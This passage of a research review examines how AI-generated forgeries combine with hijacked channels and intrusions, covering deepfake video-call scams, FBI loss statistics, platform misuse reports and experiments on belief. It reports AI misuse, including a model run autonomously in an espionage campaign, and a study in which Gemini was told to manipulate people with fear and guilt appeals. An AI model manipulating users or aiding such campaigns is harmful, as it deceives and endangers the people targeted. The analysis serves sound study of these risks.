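Attackers can also use a forged meeting to persuade someone to let them into a system. In June 2025, the security company Huntress described an attack on an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation. According to The Hacker News' *Deepfake Zoom Scam* (2025), an outside contact first messaged the employee to arrange a meeting. Several weeks later, on a group video call, the attackers used several deepfakes of the foundation's leaders to persuade the employee to download malicious software. Security Boulevard's *N. Korean Group BlueNoroff Uses Deepfake Zoom Calls in Crypto Scams* (2025) attributes the attack to BlueNoroff, a North Korean group that mainly seeks money.

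Although this was a combined attack, the fake executives played much the same role as the fake finance chief at Arup but made a different request.

A second case adds a hijacked account. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a break-in at a financial technology company that Mandiant investigated. The intruders, whom Mandiant connects to North Korea with high confidence, had taken over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account. They used it to build rapport with the victim, then arranged a fake video call. During the call, the victim saw what appeared to be a deepfake of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive, and the intruders got malicious software onto the victim's computer.

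The executive's account was a small trusted channel, and the intruders needed that trust before any video appeared. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* argues similarly that an email from a hijacked genuine account passes technical checks on the sender, and that AI can remove another reason for doubt by imitating the owner's usual style. This is plausible, but Inman and Hernandez could not measure how much the account and the video each contributed.

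The executive used another social media profile to warn contacts about the hijack, as Gary Gensler used his personal account to disown the false bitcoin post. It isn't clear whether the warning came before the call. Even a prompt warning might not have helped, because people who know someone on one network may not follow them on another.

The evidence that AI was used is weaker than the evidence of the hijack. Mandiant could not recover anything that would confirm the deepfake, so it relied on the victim's description. A victim could mistake real footage for a fake. Kaspersky's *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (2025) describes related campaigns running since at least April 2025. Kaspersky found that the fake calls in one of them showed genuine recordings of earlier victims "rather than deepfakes". IT-Online reports that some of the approaches also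 came from hijacked accounts of real entrepreneurs.

Those recordings are the closest thing to a comparison without AI. The attackers ran much the same deception with real video, so they did not need generative AI for it. AI may still have helped in other cases, because a deepfake can show someone the attackers have not recorded, such as the target's boss. Jones (2026) reports that BlueNoroff combined stolen footage with AI-generated images in a campaign that began in late 2025.

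Intruders can use what they steal in one break-in to make the next forgery. Inman and Hernandez concluded that the intruders wanted the victim's data both to steal cryptocurrency and to exploit the victim's identity in later deceptions. An estimate that counted only harm to the first victim would leave out the people deceived afterwards.

In May 2025, the FBI warned that since April, someone had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials to get into people's personal accounts. The FBI added that intruders could use officials' accounts to target their colleagues and other contacts. It did not report how many accounts the intruders had taken or confirm that they had used any this way.

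### How the last step decides the category

By December 2025, the FBI had traced the impersonations of senior U.S. officials back to 2023. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impersonators' requests included bank transfers, copies of passports, introductions to other people and access to contact lists. One cloned voice could therefore lead to a fraudulent payment from one person and a compromised account for another.

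Official statistics would generally count a forgery that leads to a breach as a cyber incident, such as malware or a data breach, and one that leads straight to a payment as fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists each complaint under only one crime type. An assessor who used only the cyber figures would miss a case like Arup's, and one who used only the fraud figures could miss the case of the cryptocurrency foundation.

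The order of events also affects how much of the harm the statistics count. If an employee pays a criminal, the loss includes the whole sum transferred, but if the employee lets in ransomware, which locks computers until someone pays, the FBI's figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and outside repairs. Some victims report no loss at all, and the FBI calls the resulting total "artificially low". Losses from stolen data are even harder to estimate. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* describes a break-in at a North American cryptocurrency company that started with a fake meeting in January 2026. The intruders stayed for 66 days and took data they could still use long after the company had removed them from its systems.

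Fake job applicants fit the categories particularly badly. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes, and who generally seem to want access to a company's network. It discusses them under employment fraud and says the dollar loss does not seem significant because money isn't usually the immediate goal. But it defines employment fraud as people wrongly believing they have a legitimate job, and losing or laundering money as a result. If a fake applicant got into a company and stole its data, neither that definition nor the recorded loss would show much about the damage.

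### What the loss figures include

The FBI's figures for 2025 show how small the AI-related part of each category is:

| Crime type | Complaints | Losses | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million | 60 | $4.3 million |
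| Malware | 893 | $19.4 million | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32.3 million | 16 | $0 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million | 22,364 | $893 million |

The FBI's definition of business email compromise includes frauds in which criminals use social engineering or computer intrusion to compromise email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting applications, with the aim of an unauthorised transfer of funds. In its discussion of AI, the FBI also gives the example of an email that merely imitates a chief executive. The $3 billion total therefore mixes frauds that involved a break-in with frauds that didn't, so readers can't tell from it how much a break-in adds.

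The "AI-related" label applies to any complaint that mentions AI, whatever the type of crime. The $893 million therefore leaves out the losses of victims who never realised that a voice was cloned. It may also include losses from bogus "AI trading" schemes in which the criminals used no AI. Investment fraud, where this second error seems most likely, accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses.

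The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and argues that this shows many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the figures don't show it, because they would be the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

The AI-related losses listed by crime type add up to about $799 million, which leaves about $95 million of the total unassigned. That unassigned amount is more than three times the AI-related figure for business email compromise, so the true figure for that category could be considerably higher.

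If the complaints are taken at face value, AI played a part in about 1% of losses from business email compromise. The average loss was about $224,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with about $122,000 in the rest. This is weak evidence that AI increases losses, because only 135 complaints mentioned AI. A single loss of about $14 million would be enough to explain the difference, and Arup lost nearly twice that. Victims who lose large sums are also more likely to investigate, and so to find out that the criminals used AI.

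The FBI associates five crime types with cyber threats: data breaches, malware, ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked devices) and the theft of phone numbers. AI-related losses for all five come to about $6 million, less than 1% of the FBI's total for AI-related losses. This small share doesn't show that forged calls rarely lead to breaches, because a company that finds malicious software may report it without knowing that a deepfake on a video call persuaded someone to install it.

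### From one employee to an audience

Unlike any hijacked broadcast, the Arup case shows that a forged face can get someone to take a costly action, and the loss is a known sum. Fraud could also provide the four-way comparison that political incidents lack, because criminals use both typed lies and synthetic media, with and without hijacked accounts. If the FBI recorded whether criminals had taken over a genuine account, researchers could compare the losses in all four groups. The criminals' choice of method would still bias the comparison, as it does for broadcasts, but researchers would have thousands of complaints to work with instead of a handful of incidents.

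The amounts lost to fraud don't indicate how much harm a forged broadcast would do. Employees are used to following a finance chief's instructions, and a request for confidentiality discourages them from checking with anyone else. About a week passed between the first contact with Arup's employee and the start of the company's inquiries, whereas Zelensky denied the surrender message within about half an hour. A public forgery reaches people who know it is false, and some of them will object at once. It also usually has to persuade many people, such as the soldiers it tells to surrender, while a company can lose $25 million when one employee is deceived.

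Known cases are also a poor guide to how common these frauds are. Ferrara treats public cases as a lower bound because many victims handle the fraud privately, and Greig believes such frauds happen more often than many people realise. Failed attempts are probably even less visible, since an employee who hangs up on a fake finance chief may never report the call. Because the numbers of successes and attempts are both unknown, Arup's loss can't be used to calculate an expected loss per deepfake.

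A fraudster with a good enough forgery may not need to break into anything, because anyone can email an employee and propose a meeting. But someone who wants a forged president to appear on a real news channel has to get into the channel's systems first. Sceptics argue that these attacks succeed because of the intrusion, which is wrong about the Arup fraud but could still be right about television.

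## Monitoring by platforms and security companies: how often the two are combined

Famous incidents can't show how common combined attacks are. Companies and governments that monitor misuse are better placed to estimate a rate because they see far more cases, most of them routine. But they mostly count AI-made propaganda and AI-assisted hacking separately, so the overlap has to be guessed, and a numerical estimate would be too precise. Combined attacks on public channels look rare, at least when the synthetic media is a face or voice that people can recognise as fake.

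### Counts of propaganda made with AI

Microsoft's category of cyber-enabled influence operations seems the natural place to look for combined attacks, although it includes operations without AI. *Iran turning to cyber-enabled influence operations for greater effect* describes how several Iranian state groups adopted such operations to bolster Palestinian resistance, stir up Shia unrest in Bahrain and oppose closer ties between Arab states and Israel. Microsoft found that the groups used them to "boost, exaggerate, or compensate for" weak access or weak attacks. For example, a group that had broken into one minor server could claim to have crippled a company.

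A count of operations that combine hacking with propaganda would be a poor measure of harm. If groups add propaganda mainly when a hack has gone badly for them, the combined operations will look less damaging than hacks alone, even if the propaganda added to the damage every time.

AP (2025) reported that Microsoft had identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024. The underlying chart is in Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, where Microsoft (2025) counts "assessed AI content samples" from state-backed groups by the date they appeared on a media platform. The number of operations can't be worked out from this count, because one operation can post many samples.

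The chart doesn't show how many samples accompanied a hack. Microsoft says groups are combining AI with phishing, stolen passwords and the recruitment of insiders, but it gives no figure. A forgery shown only on a hijacked television channel might not be counted until someone uploaded a clip to social media, where it would look like any other deepfake.

There are reasons to expect few hijackings among the 200. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports that nearly all the groups the company followed had tried AI content, but many had gone back to simple edits and to putting trusted logos on false information. By 2025 AI use was growing quickly again, and Microsoft saw some groups moving "from spectacle to saturation", flooding platforms with synthetic media to wear audiences down. Hijacking a channel suits spectacle, but groups can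 flood a platform with many low-effort posts without breaking into anything.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, counts incidents instead of samples, which is closer to what an assessor needs. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and one in four involved AI tools. The headline figures don't include the share that involved an intrusion. If hijackings made up 2% of the incidents, to take an illustrative figure, and one in four of those used AI, there would have been two or three combined attacks that year. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective and doesn't cover every region or language.

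Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to financial gain and 4% to espionage alone. Neither figure shows how many intruders wanted a channel to publish through. The ten main takeaways of the next edition (Microsoft, 2026), which covers the year to June 2026, don't update the count of AI content.

### OpenAI's case studies

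OpenAI publishes detailed cases, which show how operations fit together but not how common each type is. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concluded that threat actors typically use AI alongside traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Most of those tools don't require a break-in, so the finding isn't evidence that attacks combining AI with intrusion are typical.

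One case comes close to combining generative AI with cyber intrusion. OpenAI banned the account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, impersonating US officials and hacking dissidents' livestreams. The operation's staff also ran Chinese AI models on their own systems.

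A dissident's livestream is a small trusted channel, so the programme apparently had the means for a combined attack. But OpenAI describes the tactics separately, and hacking a livestream may have meant only cutting it off. Much of the evidence also comes from one user's reports, and officials have a reason to exaggerate when reporting on their own work. Some of the claims do have other support. US prosecutors made a similar allegation about livestreams in 2023, and OpenAI found online activity that matched several other tactics.

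The case also shows that an AI company may see only a small part of a campaign. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI had seen the planning request and the report, but the posts it then found online seemed to have been made with other companies' tools. The campaign achieved little, and no YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views.

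Another case in the same report helps show what a hijacked channel would add. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different accounts posted six of them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. This supports the view that reach depends mostly on the channel. However, the tweets differed in wording, and view counts don't show whether anyone believed them.

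Later reports include more successful operations, but still no clear combined attack. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that generated material such as social media comments and images. In October, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation that it rated 5 on a six-point scale of impact and an Iranian one that it rated 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes these as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported.

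The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America that posed as a research centre. They also released fake audio clips. In one, from May 2026, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets.

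Accounts of the two operations mention no hijacked channel. The operators built sources that looked trustworthy, or persuaded real editors to publish their material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the Russian operators claimed to have used a fake official email address. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A forger who invents a leak gets some of the benefit of a tainted leak without stealing anything. AI may therefore replace some intrusions instead of making them more harmful.

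The high ratings are based on signs that a story has spread widely, such as fact-checks and official denials, not on measured harm. Nobody has established how many people in La Paz believed the clip. It is also unclear how much AI contributed, because OpenAI mostly saw the Russians using its models to write internal reports, not campaign material.

### Anthropic's map of cyber misuse

Anthropic has published the largest of these datasets on AI-assisted hacking. The dataset uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the intruder's goal at each stage, from reconnaissance to impact.

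In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample is not random.

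Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware, while the impact tactic made up only 2.8% of the observations, or about 390. A hijacked broadcast would probably fall under impact, since ATT&CK lists defacement there. But impact also includes sabotage and ransomware, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common forged messages were. Even an entry for defacement would record only that someone had altered a site, not what the false message was or who acted on it.

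An influence goal would be hard to see in this dataset. Accounts that produced only propaganda are absent because Anthropic selected for cyber violations. An account that did both could be included, but ATT&CK describes the steps of an intrusion, and writing the script for a fake presidential address has no obvious place among them. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, as one would expect if the researchers extracted only the kinds of action it lists.

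Guru and colleagues found a similar gap. The highest-risk actor in their data, a group that used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign autonomously, used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many. The group stood out for how it chained the techniques together, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. A combined attack could likewise escape notice because each step might look ordinary on its own.

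Anthropic also gives each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding components for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Anthropic wanted someone who had built working malware to receive a high score even if no victim was known. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but the company says the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An intention to deceive the public might raise an actor's score, but a reader couldn't tell from the total why it was high.

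The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The increase is evidence that AI-assisted hacking is becoming more serious, but not that hackers are increasingly interested in spreading disinformation.

The sample is also too small to find rare events reliably. If one in 1,000 banned accounts had taken part in a combined attack, a random sample of 832 would include no such accounts about 43% of the time.

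### DISARM and attempts to join the catalogues

Researchers modelled DISARM, a catalogue for influence operations, on ATT&CK. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) traces it to two earlier frameworks that merged in 2022. One part, DISARM Red, lists what the people behind an operation do, such as creating fake accounts. C4ISRNET (2023) describes ATT&CK and DISARM as open collections of observed techniques that let analysts tag incidents consistently and share the results.

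An analyst would need ATT&CK to describe the break-in in the Ukraine 24 attack well, and DISARM to describe the deception well. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tried using both catalogues in a joint project with the EEAS. The resulting report, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (Magonara and Malatras, 2022), coded a limited set of events in both.

The framework's most useful idea is to separate primary from secondary victims. When an intruder takes over a social media account, its owner is the primary victim, but the followers may be the real target. The framework records the sector, the victim and the type of impact separately for each. For Ukraine 24, the primary victim would be the broadcaster, whose reputation was damaged, and the secondary victims would be the soldiers and civilians who saw the order to surrender. An assessor who recorded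 both would be unlikely to count only the broadcaster's repair costs.

Magonara and Malatras found that cyberattacks seemed more prominent in the early stages of influence operations, when intruders obtain material or take over the means of spreading it. That fits most of the hijackings since 2014. But they describe the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the secondary effect is "often speculative". Data on influence operations often left out the technical details of a hack. Disinformation researchers also tended to record whole operations, while cybersecurity analysts recorded single incidents, so merging the two kinds of data without adjustment could count one operation several times.

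The technical barriers have since fallen. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to convert DISARM descriptions into STIX, the standard format for sharing data on attacks. The EEAS now encodes all the incidents in its annual report in STIX. Analysts can therefore store the disinformation and intrusion parts of a combined attack in one format, although someone still has to investigate both parts first.

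A count of "hybrid threats", a category governments often use, would be far too broad to show how often the two are combined. ISD's *Foreign Hybrid Threats in the EU* (2026) quotes a definition that includes cyberattacks and information manipulation, "often combined", but also economic coercion and threats of military force.

### One event in three databases

The Ukraine 24 attack appears in at least three public databases, whose entries give different impressions of what happened. These include the OECD's monitor of AI incidents; the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI; and the non-profit CyberPeace Institute's record of cyberattacks connected with the war.

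| Database | Main subject | Hacked ticker | Forged video | Effect on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | Deepfake | Not mentioned | "Aired" on a news channel | Panic and misinformation |
| AI Incident Database | Deepfake | In an attached report, not in the title | On websites and social media | None in the title |
| CyberPeace Institute | Cyberattack | Described first | Separate report from the same day | None given |

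The OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* mentions the hacked channel, so readers can tell that the event involved an intrusion. But its AI-generated summary describes the ticker and the video as a single broadcast, although the channel probably showed only the text. It also says the incident caused panic, but there is no good public evidence of that. An assessor who relied on this entry would conclude that the deepfake was seen on television, which is probably wrong.

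The AI Incident Database's title for the incident mentions only the deepfake and where it appeared, but the attached reports give more detail. One of them, Vice's *Hacked News Channel and Deepfake of Zelenskyy Surrendering Is Causing Chaos Online* (2022), clearly distinguishes the ticker, the hacked website and the copies on social media. Vice also found a transcript of the forged speech on an archived page of Ukraine 24's website, so the intruders had apparently published the false message there as text too. That detail matters for judging what the video added, but a search of the titles would miss it.

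The CyberPeace Institute's *Cyberattack on Ukraine 24 Spreads Disinformation* is the most careful account of where each event happened. It begins with the hacked ticker, which the network had confirmed, and attributes the claim about the video to a Telegram channel. But the short description does not cover how far the video spread or whether anyone believed it.

These differences would distort any attempt to compare attacks with and without AI. A hijacking with a typed message, such as the false bitcoin announcement, belongs only in a database of cyberattacks, and an ordinary deepfake belongs only in a database of AI incidents. A combined attack can appear in both, so adding the databases would count it twice, while using just one would leave out a group needed for the comparison. A common identifier for each event would solve the double counting fairly easily.

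### Why there is no base rate

Monitoring does not reliably provide either the numerator or the denominator for a base rate. Two rates are also easy to confuse. The share of AI misuse that involves a hijacked channel is probably tiny, because so many people use AI for spam, scams and malware, but the share of hijackings that use AI could be much larger. Of the seven hijackings since 2022 compared earlier, two have strong evidence of synthetic media and a third is uncertain, but these are well-known cases, not a representative sample.

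Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that AI is one part of the wider ecosystem and that OpenAI is only one part of that. If companies don't share their findings, a combined attack can go unreported even when every company's report is accurate. Microsoft similarly says that in computer security, linking signals from different systems can reveal attacks that are invisible in any one of them.

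Companies also choose what to publish. They have good reasons to prefer cases that are new, well documented or already over, and some reason to prefer cases in which their own safeguards worked. These choices could make combined attacks look more or less common than they are. Companies may over-report combined attacks because they are unusual enough to attract attention, but a company might stay quiet about a hijacking that embarrassed a customer.

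Attacks on broadcasters are less likely to go undetected than attacks on most targets, because something like a forged presidential address on national television is meant to be seen. Monitors have probably missed few such broadcasts, and the known cases suggest no more than a few a year worldwide. Hijacked personal accounts and forged calls to a single employee are much easier to miss, and AI-written text is the hardest to detect. The number of hijackings of major channels may therefore be roughly right while the number involving AI is too low.

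Overlap between databases could give a rough idea of how many cases are missing from them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If one company had recorded 20 combined attacks and another 15, with five in common, the same method would suggest a total of about 60. The method assumes that the two companies find cases independently, which is doubtful because both are likely to notice the famous ones. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. No estimate exists at present, so even a low one would be an improvement, but companies would first have to record, for each case, whether the attacker controlled the channel and whether there was evidence of AI.

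## Experiments on belief: what a trusted source adds to a forgery

Monitoring can show who made a forgery and where it appeared, but not how many viewers believed it. Researchers can measure how the source or medium affects belief by showing people the same false message with and without a trusted name, or as video and as text. A trusted source usually makes a false message somewhat more believable, while pictures and video add less and sometimes nothing. A few experiments have varied the source and the medium together and found no sign that the two reinforce each other, but they mostly used ordinary pictures, which are a poor substitute for a convincing deepfake on a hijacked news channel.

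### Varying the source and the picture together

An experiment can reveal an interaction between source and medium only if it varies both. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) reports three such experiments. Students rated 60 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). In the first two experiments, a statement came from an expert source such as a university, from a layperson or from no named source. In the third, the statements looked like news headlines on Facebook, and the sources were real or invented news outlets. Half of the statements came with a related picture that gave no evidence for or against them.

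| Average truth rating | Expert or real outlet | No source | Layperson or invented outlet | With picture | Without picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (87 students, Norway) | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| Experiment 2 (91 students, Norway) | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
| Experiment 3 (64 participants, Germany) | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 3.58 |

The source clearly affected belief every time, while the picture had almost no effect. The two did not interact, so a picture added no more to belief in a claim from a university than in one from a stranger.

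This favours the sceptics, but the pictures only illustrated the claims. A photograph of a campus beside a claim about universities doesn't support the claim, whereas a video of a president ordering a surrender would be strong evidence if it were real. The researchers also chose sample sizes to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed a small interaction.

*A picture paints a thousand lies?* found nearly the opposite pattern. Hameleers, Powell and colleagues (2020) showed 1,404 Americans false tweets about school shootings or refugees, with or without an image. The tweets seemed to come from CNN or from ordinary citizens. Participants found tweets with images slightly more credible, whatever the source. According to Ganapini (2020), in *Research summary*, CNN's name made no difference to credibility. This may be because many Americans distrust CNN, so its name put off about as many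 people as it reassured. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about a channel that nearly everyone in its audience trusts.

Other studies resemble the case of a forgery from a trusted source in some respects but not others. *The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* (2025) found that adding out-of-context images to false claims about climate change did not make the claims more credible to 1,008 people in the United States and India. But the sources were ordinary citizens and a hyper-partisan outlet, not a mainstream broadcaster. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, 2022) used real political deepfakes, but studied them as posts from ordinary people. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review, cites work by Schaewitz and colleagues that found that neither source credibility nor manipulated images affected how credible people found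 a message.

None of these experiments tested a deepfake on a broadcaster's own channel. But their results count against a strong interaction between source and picture that would appear whenever someone adds a picture to a trusted source's claim.

### How much a trusted name adds

*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much a trusted name adds to belief in a lie. In the experiment, 2,580 British WhatsApp users each saw one mocked-up message about climate change or voter identification and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). The message was true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source.

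| Average rating | No source | BBC News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True message | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False message | 1.65 | 1.89 |

The BBC logo raised the credibility rating of a false message by 0.24 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This made a false message with the logo about as credible as a true message without it. The logo raised the ratings of true and false messages by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart.

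People who saw the BBC's name were also less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, and more likely to say they would stay silent. Their silence matters because on a private messaging app, other users are often the only people who can object. The name made no significant difference to whether people intended to check the claim. Checking the BBC's website would expose a forgery that used a pasted logo, but not a story that intruders had put on the website.

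Measured as a share of the rating scale, this effect is close to the one that Nadarevic and colleagues found. A trusted source raised their students' ratings by 6 to 8% of the scale's length compared with no source, and it raised the rating of a false WhatsApp message by 6%. The source explained much less of the variation in credibility ratings on WhatsApp (less than 1%) than in the first student experiment (37%), but most of that gap comes from the designs. Each student rated many statements from different sources, which makes the source stand out and lets the researchers account for differences in how trusting people are.

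A trusted name makes a false message modestly more believable. The average rating for a false message with the BBC's name was still just below 2, the rating for "I am not sure if it is true or false".

These experiments probably underestimate how much more believable a lie becomes when it appears on a hijacked channel. Anyone can paste a logo into a message, and people who know this may discount it. Viewers who see a report on the television channel they watch every evening have less reason to doubt that it comes from that channel. The effect of a real hijack might be much larger than the one measured here, but nobody knows by how much.

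The effect also depends on the audience. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in Hong Kong by Tsang, who attributed a story about police and protesters to a pro-opposition news outlet, an online forum or no source. Across the whole sample, the source made no difference to whether people thought the story was false. It mattered only for supporters of the disputed extradition bill who saw the pro-opposition outlet's name. The value of a hijacked channel to a forger depends on how much the message's intended audience trusts it, which national trust surveys may not capture.

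Cruder signs of status also make deepfakes seem more credible. *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 518 people. Participants found deepfakes more credible when the account had more followers and the video was more popular, and high-definition deepfakes deceived them better than blurry ones. The researchers seem to have varied the account and the video quality in separate experiments, so they could not show whether a well-followed account adds more credibility to a sharp fake than to a blurry one.

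### Video compared with audio and text

If AI adds much to a hijacked channel, it most likely does so by turning a typed lie into a video of a person speaking. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps. *Video fake news believed more, shared more than text and audio versions* (Swayne, 2021) reports that about 58% of people who watched a fake news video on an instant-messaging app believed it, compared with 48% of those who heard the same story as audio. But *How powerful are deepfakes in spreading misinformation?* (Price, 2021) describes research with 5,750 people in which false video was no more effective than audio or text headlines.

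The subject of the lie may explain some of the disagreement. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text alone, with an AI-generated image, or with a video. Participants found all three versions about equally credible for claims about the missing airliner MH370, but found the video more credible for claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The video was real footage presented in a false context, so the most effective version needed no AI. Forgers have much more real footage to relabel from a war than from the disappearance of MH370.

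Ordinary video editing doesn't reliably make a lie more believable either. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) reports experiments with 874 and 733 people in which lies based on edited video were no more credible than lies in text or still images.

Tech Policy Press' *Video may be more believable than text* describes an MIT study of unmanipulated clips, which found that people can believe video more than text without changing their opinions much. The researchers warn that video may still have a large effect outside the laboratory, because it attracts more attention from people scrolling through a feed. This advantage would matter less on a hijacked television channel, whose viewers are already watching, than on social media, where most people saw the forged Zelensky video.

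Video can even make a forgery easier to detect. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, researchers asked 41,313 people to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. Their accuracy was 43% for transcripts, 74% for audio and about 82% for video with sound. Video lets people judge the voice, the face and how well they match, as well as the words. An intruder with a poor deepfake may do better with a typed message.

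The people in this test knew that some of the speeches were fake. In the large experiment, the researchers also told them how common the fakes were and whether each speech had been real. Television viewers get no such warning, so they would probably catch fewer fakes. Because the test measures whether people notice a fake when they look for one, it doesn't measure how many would believe it during an ordinary news broadcast.

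The forgeries in many of these experiments are also out of date. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a critical review, found that they varied widely in sound quality, lip movements and realism, and that some came from YouTube or an art project. If viewers believed a video no more than text because its lip movements were poor, the result would not apply to a forger who can now buy a convincing clip for a few dollars. Better technology would help very little, however, if viewers doubted the video because they found its claim implausible.

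### Fakes that viewers do not believe

A forgery can mislead people even when they doubt that it is real. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw deepfakes, simpler edits or out-of-context video. Some people formed false beliefs even from fakes they rated as not very credible. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) similarly reports that, across three experiments, visible flaws made a deepfake less credible but had little effect on what people learned from it.

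Deepfakes can damage reputations in the same way. Researchers made one deepfake in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the US Capitol rioters, and another in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, seemed to give an extremist speech about immigrants. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the videos hurt both politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

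An assessment that counts only the people who believed a forgery could miss some of the harm. This matters more for a smear than for a false order to surrender. A viewer may think less of a politician even after watching an obvious fake, but a soldier who knows that an order is fake is unlikely to obey it.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbot experiments test a different kind of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Google DeepMind experiments on steering people's attitudes. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They assigned about two-thirds to chat with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, and the rest to read cards that argued for one side. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one chat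 condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive.

The chatbot was generally more effective than the cards on investments and, less strongly, on public policy, but only partly so on health. It changed more minds than the cards did when the researchers told it to manipulate people, but without that instruction it was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards.

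The study also measured small actions, which most belief experiments do not. In the policy experiments, people who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they were more willing to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. The health conversations had no significant effect on either action. If people whose beliefs have changed often don't make a small donation, a survey answer is a weak guide to whether someone would evacuate a town or put down a weapon.

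Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it often made no difference to what people did or believed. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, possibly because the model used them most on people who were already resisting. The study still weakens the assumption that a more manipulative message must be more effective.

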